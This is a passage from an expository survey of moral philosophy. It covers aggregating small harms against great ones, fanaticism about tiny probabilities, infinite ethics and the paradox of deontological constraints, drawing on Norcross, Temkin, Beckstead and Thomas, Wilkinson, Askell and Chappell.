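Perhaps, then, lesser harms can together outweigh a somewhat greater one, but headaches can never outweigh a death. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that this position is unstable. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but one sprain is surely not worse than billions of headaches. Likewise, one broken ankle is not worse than a great many sprains. If something similar is true all the way up, we can build a chain:

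| Outcome | Change from the line above |
|---|---|
| 1 person dies | |
| 1,000 people suffer severe mutilation | 1,000 mutilations in place of 1 death |
| 1,000,000 people break a leg | 1,000 broken legs for each mutilation |
| 100,000,000 people sprain an ankle | 100 sprains for each broken leg |
| 10,000,000,000 people have a mild headache | 100 headaches for each sprain |

The figures for death, broken legs and headaches are Norcross's, and the other two lines fill the gaps. Anyone who doubts that one of the outcomes is worse than the one above it can raise the number of victims or insert more injuries in between. If every step makes things worse, transitivity implies that ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death. There aren't ten billion people, but the argument needs only that some number of headaches would be worse than one death. The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion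 has the same structure.

Somebody could hold that no number of mutilations is worse than one death. Norcross replies that it would then be worse for one person to die than for everyone in the universe to be severely mutilated. A break lower down the chain, say between broken legs and sprains, seems even less plausible. He also considers the view that a death and a vast number of headaches are incomparable. The objector wants killing someone to prevent the headaches to be wrong and refusing to be permissible. But if a permissible act must be at least as good as every alternative, both are wrong, and if it is enough that no alternative is better, both are permissible.

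Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin construct similar chains within a single life. In the example from Rachels (1998), the first outcome is a year of excruciating agony, the second is 100 years of slightly milder pain, the third is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that, and so on through the alphabet to 10⁵⁰ years of very mild pain. Temkin begins with two years of torture and doubles the time at each step. After 24 steps, the torture has become a hangnail that lasts more than 32 million years. Because only one person suffers in these versions, we can't explain what is wrong with the conclusion by saying that nobody experiences the total, as Taurek could, or that one person suffers for the comfort of others.

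Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that such a chain might never reach its end. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail an intensity of 1. Intensities of 51, 34.3, 26 and so on, each equal to 1 plus a smaller fraction of 100, approach 1 but never reach it. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, points out that we can fix the size of the drop in advance. If each step lowers the intensity by one unit, 99 steps are enough, and it is just as plausible that a much longer pain can make up for a drop of that size. Besides, people can't distinguish infinitely many intensities of pain.

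### Accepting the conclusion

Norcross accepts that enough headaches are worse than a death. As a consequentialist, he also accepts that one may kill an innocent person to prevent that many headaches. He argues that most of us already accept a similar trade-off. If the national speed limit were 50 miles per hour, far fewer Americans would die on the roads, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet few people think the government must impose that limit. Anyone who does has to explain why it shouldn't be lowered further, to 40 or 30.

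Norcross considers three possible differences between the two cases and finds that none matters morally. The first is that we can't tell which victims a lower speed limit would have saved. But a governor who bombs a city to kill its few survivors without knowing who they are is no better than one who writes down their names first. The second is that some victims chose to drive fast, but others were pedestrians or children. The third is that a higher limit only lets people die, whereas the original case involves killing. But suppose Fred is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in the next town, and he passes a drowning baby while hurrying to catch his train. Letting her drown seems just as bad as the killing in the original case.

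Fast roads may still differ from the headache case. Most people who run the risks of fast roads also enjoy the benefits for decades, so the bargain may be a good one for each of them. Norcross is right that our reaction to the headache case wouldn't change if we cured the victim's own headache before killing her, but the cure wouldn't make the bargain a good one for her.

Norcross's next paper on the subject, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), deals with risk directly, starting from two comparisons. It seems better for one person to die than for five million people to each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. It also seems better for them all to run that risk than for them all to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. By transitivity, one death is better than five million of these headaches. This argument needs no long series of injuries,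 but it depends on treating many small risks as equivalent to several deaths. Tomlin notes that Michael Otsuka opposes adding up many people's complaints about a low risk of death when one person faces certain serious harm. If we follow Otsuka here, we save one person and let about five others die, though we don't yet know who they will be.

Norcross also doubts that our intuitions about the ends of the chain are reliable. In Temkin's example, two years of torture in a life of 32 million years is proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty. Nobody can really imagine such a life, or a hangnail that lasts as long. This is a good reason to distrust our reaction to Temkin's case, but a weaker reason to distrust our reaction to the transmitter room. There we can picture both an hour of agony and missing fifteen minutes of football, and only the size of the audience is hard to imagine.

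### Doubting transitivity

Rachels thinks we should reject transitivity instead. Temkin has also argued against it, but he is more cautious in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, quotes him as "loath" to give up either transitivity or the other convictions that conflict with it. Temkin explains the conflict by suggesting that different factors may matter in different comparisons. On this view, the longer of two almost equally intense pains is worse, but length doesn't matter when we compare torture with a hangnail, because they differ in kind. If so, we have no reason to expect all the comparisons to fit into a single ranking.

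That is hard to make precise, though it sounds reasonable. Temkin once suggested scoring two years of torture as a 7 on a scale of badness from 0 to 10, while a hangnail never scores more than 1, however long it lasts. Norcross points out that if each life in the chain is worse than the one before, each must have a higher score. The scores therefore rise from 7, so the last life, the one with the hangnail, can't score 1 or less.

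Giving up transitivity also makes some choices impossible to get right. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver can press one of three buttons. One button leads to one death, another to a million broken legs, and the third to ten billion headaches. If he does nothing, all three happen. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Then whichever button he presses, he should have pressed another.

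Pummer argues that dropping transitivity doesn't stop the chain of comparisons from torture to hangnail pain. We can compare every pain with the same two years of torture. Three years of torture is worse. If we make the pain slightly milder, some longer period of it, perhaps ten years, should still be worse than the two years of torture. The same should be true each time we make the pain slightly milder and extend it further. By the end, some enormous period of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture, and we have never used transitivity to infer one comparison from two others.

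To block this argument, one must find two almost equally intense pains such that enough of the stronger is worse than two years of torture, but no amount of the weaker is. Temkin could say that these two pains differ in kind, but it is odd that such a slight change in intensity would make that difference. The original steps rest on the conviction that a big enough difference in duration always offsets a slight difference in intensity, and Pummer thinks this conviction is an equally good reason to doubt such a sudden change. He concludes that the chains give us at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

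Other critics doubt the individual steps. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity* attributes their appeal to a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are much alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other. We may therefore overlook each small drop in intensity, even though many such drops add up to the difference between torture and a hangnail. This explanation is plausible, but a shortcut can still give the right answer, and it is hard to believe that slightly milder torture for a hundred times as long isn't worse.

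### Counting only the harms that are close enough

Most people want to save a large group from paralysis rather than one person from death, and one person from death rather than any number from headaches. Limited aggregation is the view that both judgments are right, because we may add up lesser harms only when each is serious enough compared with the greater one. Mann (2026) defends a version in which claims to help are "relevant" to each other when they are close enough in strength.

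*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) sets out a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to our help. The claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength. The football viewers' claims are trivial compared with Jones's, so we leave those claims out and free him.

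This principle is about whom to help, not which outcome is better. Its pairwise verdicts can still form a circle, because it can favour each larger group in the chain over the one before, yet favour the dying person over the people with headaches. Tomlin thinks this is less troubling than a circle in judgements about which outcome is better. But the principle doesn't help with Temkin's chain, where one person has all the pains and there are no competing claims.

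When we can save only one of three groups, a group we won't save can affect which of the other two we should save. In Tomlin's examples, 10 severe impairments outweigh a death, 10 mild impairments outweigh a severe one, and mild impairments don't count against a death. If we can save either 10 people from severe impairment or 100 from mild impairment, we should save the 100. But if we also have the option of saving a dying person, the mild impairments no longer count, and we should save the 10. Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that it would be disrespectful to let someone die to prevent mild impairments, but not to prevent severe ones. That seems a fair answer, and Tomlin accepts it.

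### Horton's wards

Joe Horton argued in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that limited aggregation faces a worse problem when one side includes people with different injuries. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2025) restates the problem with four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Each harm counts as much as two of the next most serious, and a harm is relevant to another that is at most two places worse. So four lost limbs balance a death, and four lost fingers balance a case of paraplegia, but lost fingers don't count against a death.

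Suppose a hospital has to choose between wards:

| Choice | One side | Other side | Whom to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 dying person | 5 people losing a limb | the 5, since 4 would balance the death |
| Separate | 100 people facing paraplegia | 1,000 people losing a finger | the 1,000, since 400 would balance the paraplegia |
| Merged | 1 dying person and 100 facing paraplegia | 5 people losing a limb and 1,000 losing a finger | ? |

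If the hospital sticks to its earlier verdicts, it treats the people losing limbs and fingers. But if the choice had been only between the dying person and the thousand lost fingers, it would have had to save the dying person. So he would die because a hundred people facing paraplegia were added to his side and only five people losing a limb were added to the other. This is absurd, because his side gained more people, and their injuries are worse. If the hospital instead treats the dying person and the hundred, it reverses both earlier verdicts just because administrators merged the wards.

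Hart argues that the hospital should save the dying person and the hundred. He shows that no version of limited aggregation can avoid such reversals, because we could also have paired the wards differently. If we set the dying person against the fingers, and the paraplegia against the limbs, we should save the dying person in the first pairing and the hundred in the second. Hart explains the verdict in the merged case by proposing that we match claims with the closest relevant claims on the other side. The hundred cases of paraplegia easily outweigh the five lost limbs. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, so the fingers don't count. Hart adds that it is more respectful to tell people who lose a limb that we were preventing paraplegia than to tell people facing paraplegia that we were saving fingers.

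Horton had anticipated something like this. Suppose we save each group by pressing a button, with one pair of buttons on our left and another on our right. If our arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, we seem to face two separate choices, and we should save the limbs and then the fingers. With slightly longer arms, we could press two buttons together and save the dying person and the hundred, but surely our duty doesn't depend on the length of our arms.

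Hart replies that whether we face one choice or two depends on whether the choices constrain each other. If we can press either button on the right whatever we press on the left, we face two choices, even if we press both buttons together. If the wiring means that saving the limbs rules out preventing the paraplegia, we face one. This deals with the arms, but some oddness remains. When the buttons are independent, we should save the limbs and fingers, although we could have saved the dying person and the hundred. When they are linked, we must save the dying person and the hundred. Both outcomes are available in each case, yet which one we should bring about depends on whether we could also have combined part of one with part of the other.

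### Tomlin's lifeboat

Tomlin objects that "the strongest competing claim" is ambiguous. It might mean the strongest claim anyone has, or the strongest claim anyone on the other side has.

Suppose a claim counts only if it is relevant to the strongest claim held by anyone. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment rather than 10 others from severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. Mild impairments are not relevant to death, so the 100 no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew must now turn round, only because someone it was on its way to save is dying.

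If we decide whether a claim counts by comparing it only with claims on the other side, the crew can carry on, but a different case causes trouble. Suppose ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death. We now add one mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The single mild impairment counts, because it competes only with severe impairments and other mild ones. The billion don't count, because they compete with a death. The extra claim could lead us to save the dying person, even though we added a billion equally strong claims to the other side.

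Tomlin tries two further rules, finds similar problems with both, and suspects that every rule will have them. But Hart's matching seems to handle these two cases. In the lifeboat case, the ten severe impairments can't outweigh both the death and the hundred mild impairments, whichever we match them with first, so the crew carries on. In the case with a billion, one mild impairment cancels another, and the ten severe impairments still outweigh the death. Limited aggregation can therefore give sensible verdicts in these cases, if we accept the reversals that Hart accepts.

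### What each position must accept

Full aggregation requires us to leave Jones in pain if the audience is large enough, and to let someone die if enough people have headaches. Anyone who holds that one death is worse than any number of lesser harms must let the whole population suffer mutilation to save one person. Taurek must toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or a million. Most people would call each of these verdicts monstrous. Rachels can keep his judgments about the pains, but he must say that some choices have no right answer. He must also explain why enough of one pain can be worse than torture when no amount of a slightly milder pain can be.

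In a single choice between two groups, limited aggregation implies nothing as shocking as these verdicts. Its worst implications come from repeated choices. Suppose we can either save one person's life or spare ten billion people an hour's headache. Limited aggregation requires us to save the life. If we face the same choice 700,000 times, with the same ten billion people, we save 700,000 lives, and all ten billion have a headache for about eighty years. Nearly all of them would surely have preferred a one in 14,000 risk of dying.

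Horton raises a challenge of this kind, using cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk, and argues that we should instead reject the principles about choices over time that Horton relies on. A limited aggregationist might also say that eighty years of headaches is a grave harm, so these people's claims become relevant once we consider the whole series. That seems right, but then whether we should save a dying person today depends on how many more headaches the same people will get from choices we haven't made yet.

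## What happens with tiny probabilities and infinite numbers?

Norcross's chain trades the severity of a harm against the number of people who suffer it, and a similar chain trades the size of a benefit against the chance of getting it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an example. You are on your deathbed, there is no afterlife, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

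| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks good on its own. But if you accept all 50,000, you have exchanged a guaranteed year of life for about 2 chances in 10²² of any further life at all, so you will almost certainly die that night.

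The same thing happens with other goods, such as lives saved. Suppose a large enough increase in the number of people saved can always make up for a slight fall in the probability of saving them. We can then start with saving a thousand people for certain and repeatedly cut the probability by 0.1 per cent, each time raising the number saved enough to make the new prospect better than the last. After about 27,600 cuts, the probability is below one in a trillion. By transitivity, a chance of less than one in a trillion of saving some vast number of people is better than saving the thousand. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this kind of thing reckless.

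Anyone who avoids recklessness and keeps transitivity must hold that at some step in the series a slight drop in probability outweighs any gain, or at least that the larger gamble is not better. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Their definition includes people who decline to compare the two gambles, so leaving the ranking incomplete does not avoid timidity.

Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this answer, but they think it would be fair to take the paradox as evidence for it. It protects poorly against the devil, though, because anyone who accepts each trade on its merits ends up with the same ticket as a reckless person.

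### Refusing a trade

Perhaps the good has an upper limit. If ten billion more years of happy life would be almost as good for you as any larger number, a further increase isn't worth even a tiny risk. An upper limit is believable for one person's life but much less so for lives saved, since the thousandth rescue seems to matter as much as the first. Standard forms of utilitarianism agree that it matters as much. They also rank prospects by expected value (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability), which makes them reckless.

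An upper limit on value also has strange effects when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose a fair coin will give you ten billion years of happy life if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Someone offers to raise the ten billion years to 10⁸⁰ in return for one more second of misery on tails. If the value of ten billion happy years is close enough to the limit, the limit implies that you should refuse.

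Beckstead and Thomas have two further objections, which apply to every timid theory. Suppose that, on such a theory, a 9.9 per cent chance of saving people is never better than a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000, however many people the first would save. We can get from the 10 per cent chance to the 9.9 per cent chance by steps that all look like clear improvements. The first step raises the number saved from 1,000 to 10,000 in 99 per cent of the winning cases and lowers it to 999 in the rest. The next raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After a thousand steps, we have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise save nobody.

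The other objection concerns events we can't affect. Let *N* be a trillion times *n*, and let the probability *p* be a trillion times the probability *q*. We can choose one of two projects for creating good lives, while a distant galaxy may contain some good lives whatever we do:

| | With probability *p* | With probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | *n* lives | none | none |
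| Small project adds | none | *n* lives | none |
| Large project adds | *N* lives | none | none |

The large project offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, so it is surely better. But if we count the distant galaxy, the small project gives *n* lives with probability *p* + *q*, and the large one gives *n* + *N* lives with the very slightly lower probability *p*. In at least one case of this form, a timid theory implies that the large project is not better.

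These implications are bizarre, but perhaps not monstrous. Timidity about suffering is harder to excuse. It implies that, for some amount of torture and some probability of it, we need not prefer that risk to a very slightly smaller risk of any greater amount, even 10⁸⁰ times as much.

### Accepting every trade

Recklessness conflicts with a principle that is hard to doubt. The principle is that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every result the other could have. On a reckless theory, there is a series of benefits where a 1/2 chance of the first is better than some modest benefit for certain, a 1/4 chance of the second is better than the first for certain, a 1/8 chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble that combines all these chances is better than each of its possible results, so whatever you win, you should want to give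 it back and play again. The principle then implies that the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

Given very weak assumptions, the reckless must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, and would continue until they were completely certain that it would fail. Even when the reckless reach ordinary conclusions, they do so for odd reasons. Their main reason not to smoke might be that they could then live until somebody discovers how to give them infinite value.

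*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) nevertheless accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. In its main example, you can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or to research that has a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson thinks the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the malaria charity would save a billion people. He admits that this conflicts with his own intuition.

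He thinks we should distrust that intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a good reason not to round small risks down to zero, but a weaker reason to accept the wager, which seems appalling even to people who understand how small the chance is and don't treat it as zero.

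Wilkinson's better argument involves uncertainty about the past. Suppose a gamble with a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than saving one person for certain. The total value of the world includes whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know little. Saving one person takes the world past a given total only if the world was already less than one life short of it. If our uncertainty about the past is wide enough, it is more likely that the world is short by some amount and the gamble makes up the difference. The gamble is then more likely to take the world past any total we pick, which makes it the better choice by a principle called Stochastic Dominance.

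Suppose that years of archaeology could tell us exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. Whatever we learned, we would deny that the gamble was better, since a known past that we can't change shouldn't affect the choice. So anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes prefer the gamble while knowing that they would give up that preference whatever they learned. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

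Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, turns this reasoning against Wilkinson. Suppose two independent gambles are each better than all of their possible results, and the second pays slightly more than the first at every stage. By Stochastic Dominance, the second is better. But whatever the second turns out to pay, that result is no better than playing the first. If we should already accept a conclusion that we would reach no matter what we learned, then the second gamble is not better. So Wilkinson's premises are inconsistent with his conclusion.

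Russell finds a similar fault in the general principle behind the galaxy argument, that what happens far away makes no difference to which option is better. Let gamble W save 2, 4, 8, … people with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and let X and Y each save one person fewer (1, 3, 7, …) with the same probabilities. W is better than either. If distant events don't matter, then W here and another W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. But we can link the gambles by giving both copies of W the same result and tossing a coin. On heads, X saves one person and Y saves one fewer than the two Ws combined, and on tails they swap. X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always save as many people as the two Ws. So the principle implies that one pair is better than the other even though both always save the same total.

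A defender can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many possible results, and the galaxy argument still works. Russell sees no good reason to believe the restricted principle but not the general one, though he doesn't claim that fanaticism is false. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends a related argument against him. Russell calls all the resulting consistent views "very strange". This is milder than McMahan's charge, but letting a billion people die for 1 chance in 10¹⁰⁰ is surely intolerable as well as strange.

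### Ignoring minute chances

Some philosophers would ignore outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold. Bradley Monton defends this by arguing that we live only once, and not for long enough to expect bets on such improbable outcomes to pay off. He is replying to the usual argument for maximising expected value, that someone who does so over enough choices will almost certainly do better in the long run.

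Wilkinson grants that this has some force when only your own life is at stake. In morality, he says, what matters is how the whole world goes, and many people make choices that affect it. But if ten billion people each took an independent gamble every second for ten billion years, they would take only about 3 × 10²⁷ gambles, so a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would almost certainly never come up. Wilkinson's reply works for such chances only if there are far more agents than that, and he thinks the world may contain infinitely many.

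Nicholas Smith defends ignoring tiny probabilities in another way. He argues that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so if they may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they must also be allowed to ignore outcomes with a probability below some small margin. Wilkinson objects that the rule allowing this margin would need its own margin, and so on, until we could ignore everything.

The threshold also causes trouble because, if we describe outcomes in enough detail, every one is extremely improbable and we would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the view by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of results, except to break ties. But on the repaired view, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

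Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that refusing to be fanatical in every case conflicts with three modest principles: that "better than" never runs in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. According to an online summary of the paper, he thinks sceptics should adopt preferences that leave some of these gambles unranked. Such preferences don't require anyone to let the billion die, but they give up the demand that a theory be complete.

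### Infinitely many people

Some cosmological theories imply that the universe contains infinitely many people. A very simple case then causes a contradiction without any uncertainty. Number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that each is either happy or has a neutral life:

| World | Happy | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Evens | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | everyone else |
| Fourths | 4, 8, 12, 16, … | everyone else |

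According to the Pareto principle, a world is better than another with the same people if it is better for some of them and worse for none. Evens is better than Fourths for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody, so Evens is the better world.

But we can turn one world into the other by relabelling people. Person 2, who is happy in Evens, gets the label 4, person 4 gets 8, person 6 gets 12, and so on. The neutral people get the remaining labels in order. Everyone now has exactly one label, and the happy people have the same labels as in Fourths. If it makes no moral difference who is who, the two worlds are equally good. This couldn't happen with finitely many people, because relabelling never changes how many are happy.

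Dropping the Pareto principle would mean that making infinitely many people happy, without making anyone worse off, might be no improvement. Releasing infinitely many people from torment might be no improvement either. Hardly anyone could accept that. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Amanda Askell warned that rejecting the principle could also change what we should think about finite cases.

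One can keep the principle and require indifference between two worlds only when finitely many people swap places. No finite number of swaps turns Evens into Fourths, so the contradiction disappears. This weaker requirement keeps most of what people want from impartiality, but it leaves many pairs of worlds unranked.

Another proposal is to count happy people within a region of space and let the region grow. If people stand in numerical order, the first thousand include 500 happy people in Evens and 250 in Fourths, so Evens stays ahead. But suppose people stand in different places in the two worlds. In Evens there are nine neutral people between each happy person and the next, and in Fourths there are nine happy people between each neutral person and the next. Both arrangements are possible because each world has infinitely many people of both kinds. As the region grows, it now contains about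 nine times as many happy people in Fourths as in Evens. The method can therefore violate the Pareto principle by ranking Fourths higher, even though everyone who is happy in Fourths is also happy in Evens.

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, keeps the Pareto principle and a weaker form of impartiality, which says that if one world is at least as good as another, the same must hold for any pair of worlds that differs from the first pair only in who is who. Together with transitivity and the assumption that people could exchange places, these principles lead to what Askell calls "ubiquitous incomparability" between infinite worlds.

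Two more worlds show how this can happen. In Odds, only the odd-numbered people are happy. In Rest, everyone is happy except every fourth person. Suppose that Evens and Odds are comparable. Relabelling people can swap the two worlds, so if either is at least as good as the other, the reverse is also true, and they are equally good. Fourths and Rest are a pair of the same kind, so they are equally good too. By the Pareto principle, Evens is better than Fourths, so Odds must be better than Rest. But everyone who is happy in Odds is also happy in Rest, along with persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, so Rest is better than Odds. This contradiction shows that Evens and Odds are incomparable, and so are Fourths and Rest.

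This is a serious drawback. If we again replace neutral lives with torment, we can't say that having three in every four people in torment is worse than having one in every four.

Marginal Revolution's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a blog post about the thesis, objects that a gift of ice cream makes someone better off whatever the rest of the cosmos contains. The Pareto principle already gives that verdict. If a choice affects only finitely many people, we can add up the gains and losses even when it helps some and harms others. Problems arise when a choice affects infinitely many people, and Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, regard some of these cases as a substantial unresolved problem.

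### Theories that are not consequentialist

Beckstead and Thomas rank prospects without claiming that we must always choose the best one. They also set aside cases where rights are at stake. A deontologist could therefore agree that the research in Wilkinson's wager has the better prospects and still hold that we owe it to the person with malaria to save them. But when no rights are at stake, as in the choice between energy policies, a deontologist who cares about outcomes still has to weigh probability against numbers. Deontologists also face the problem of deciding how likely an act must be to kill someone before a prohibition on killing applies.

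Limited aggregation can explain why we should save the dying person, and it doesn't need to limit the value of lives to do so. Each person whom the research might benefit has only a minute chance of benefiting, so their claims are too weak to compete with that of somebody who will certainly die without our help. But claims backed by almost equal probabilities are relevant to each other, so the verdicts of limited aggregation can form a circle here too. If the trades come one at a time, following it means accepting each of them and ending up with the same minute chance.

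The infinite case is easier for theories based on what we owe to individuals. If we had to choose between Evens and Fourths, persons 2, 6, 10 and so on could complain if we chose Fourths, and nobody could complain if we chose Evens. That settles the choice without ranking the worlds, so the contradiction doesn't arise. But either choice between Fourths and Rest leaves infinitely many people with an equally strong complaint. Such a theory seems to have no more reason to help three people in every four than to help one in every four, unless it gives weight to where people are.

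## Is it consistent to forbid a harm that prevents worse harms?

Deontologists can avoid some of the trouble with ranking outcomes, since they don't think we must always bring about the best one. But their prohibitions, which philosophers call constraints, raise a puzzle called the paradox of deontology. If killing an innocent person is so terrible, it seems there should be as little of it as possible. Why, then, is it wrong to kill one person when that is the only way to stop five murders?

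Robert Nozick raised the question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is about to rampage through a neighbourhood, and punishing an innocent man for the crime would calm it. Somebody who wanted as few violations of rights as possible, whoever commits them, would punish him. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He thought rights limit what we may do to people in pursuing our goals, because people are not merely means to each other's ends. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler allowed people to give their own lives and projects extra weight, but he found no good explanation, including Nozick's, of why it should be wrong to commit one violation that prevents several others just like it.

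The puzzle arises for injuring and lying as well as killing. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes a person who can do one of these things to someone and thereby stop two other people from doing the same to two other victims. Most of us think this would still be wrong.

"Killing is terrible" and "do not kill one person to prevent five killings" contradict each other only if we add that we should minimise terrible acts, whoever performs them, and deontologists deny that. Other duties don't work that way either. If you have promised to meet a friend, it would be odd to think that you must stand her up so that two strangers will keep their promises. The paradox still needs explaining, though. Bruns (2021) distinguishes several versions of it, depending on whether the puzzle is about a deontologist's concerns, goals or preferences, or about value.

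### Whose duty, and whose rights?

The most common explanation is that each person's duty concerns their own conduct. You and the five murderers each have a duty not to kill. Your duty doesn't require you to keep the number of killings low, so you fulfil it by not killing, even if they don't fulfil theirs. Philosophers call such duties agent-relative.

This can't be the whole explanation. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009) retells a case of Judith Jarvis Thomson's in which a doctor has poisoned five patients to murder them. He repents, but can save them only by taking the organs of a healthy sixth patient. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, and if he cuts up the sixth, he will have murdered only one. A duty to minimize one's own murders would therefore require him to cut up the sixth, and hardly anyone thinks he may. A deontologist can consistently reply that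 the duty concerns what the doctor does now, not his lifetime total. But that makes the duty look even less like a concern for victims and more like a concern with keeping one's hands clean at that moment.

Frances Kamm starts from the victim instead. In her view, constraints express people's inviolability, meaning that others may not harm them in certain ways for the sake of a greater good. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five, because it would be permissible to use any of them in the same way. If it is wrong, the five murders still happen, but the murderers act impermissibly and their victims remain just as inviolable. How inviolable people are depends on what it is permissible to do to them, not on how often others act impermissibly, so killing one to save five cannot make people more inviolable.

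It is less clear that inviolability is the status that matters most. People might also have a high status because others must go to great lengths to save them, and they have less of that status if we must let five die rather than harm one. And even if it would be good to be inviolable, it doesn't follow that we are. Kamm's account works best as a description of what people respect when they already believe in constraints. That answers the charge of inconsistency, though it won't persuade a consequentialist.

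### What should a bystander hope for?

Richard Yetter Chappell thinks the real trouble starts when we ask what everybody else should want. He set out his argument in a draft, *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), and later published a stronger version, *Preference and Prevention*, in the journal *Free & Equal*. Five people are each about to murder someone. A sixth agent, whom Chappell calls Protagonist, may be able to stop all five murders by killing another innocent person. There are four outcomes to compare:

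| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person, which stops the five murders | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to stop the five murders, but they happen anyway | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun, and the five murders happen too | 6 |

Chappell's argument has four premises:

1. Everyone should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five, because the killing in the latter is wrong.
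2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention, where "vastly" means by more than one ordinary murder.
3. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings.
4. Five Killings is not vastly preferable to Six Killings.

Premise 4 is true by definition, since the two outcomes differ by exactly one ordinary murder. Premise 3 is also hard to deny, because the same six people die at the same hands, and Protagonist's trying to save lives can't make that worse than if he had killed for fun. Chappell puts most weight on premise 2. Once Protagonist has killed his victim, nothing will bring her back, and the only open question is whether five more people die. Anyone who doesn't care much more about those five deaths than about a single murder isn't taking the five people seriously.

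Suppose we score the outcomes by how preferable they are, with one ordinary murder lowering a score by 1. If Six Killings scores 0, then Five Killings scores 1. Failed Prevention scores at least 0, and One Killing to Prevent Five must score more than 1 point above Failed Prevention. One Killing to Prevent Five therefore scores higher than Five Killings, which contradicts premise 1. In the published version, Chappell weakens premise 1 to the claim that a neutral bystander *may* prefer Five Killings, and he still derives a contradiction.

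The philosopher Kieran Setiya, who believes in constraints, had already defended the preference for Five Killings. He argued that when only a wrongful killing could save people, "the damage has been done". In his view, their situation is as bad as if they were certain to die, and the extra killing only makes things worse. Chappell replies that if the damage has been done, it can't matter very much whether the rescue succeeds, which contradicts premise 2.

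A deontologist's best reply is to reject premise 1. Chappell calls deontology "robust" if it implies that everyone should want people to respect constraints, and "quiet" if constraints give reasons only to the person who would break them. A quiet deontologist holds that Protagonist must not kill, but that everyone else should hope he does.

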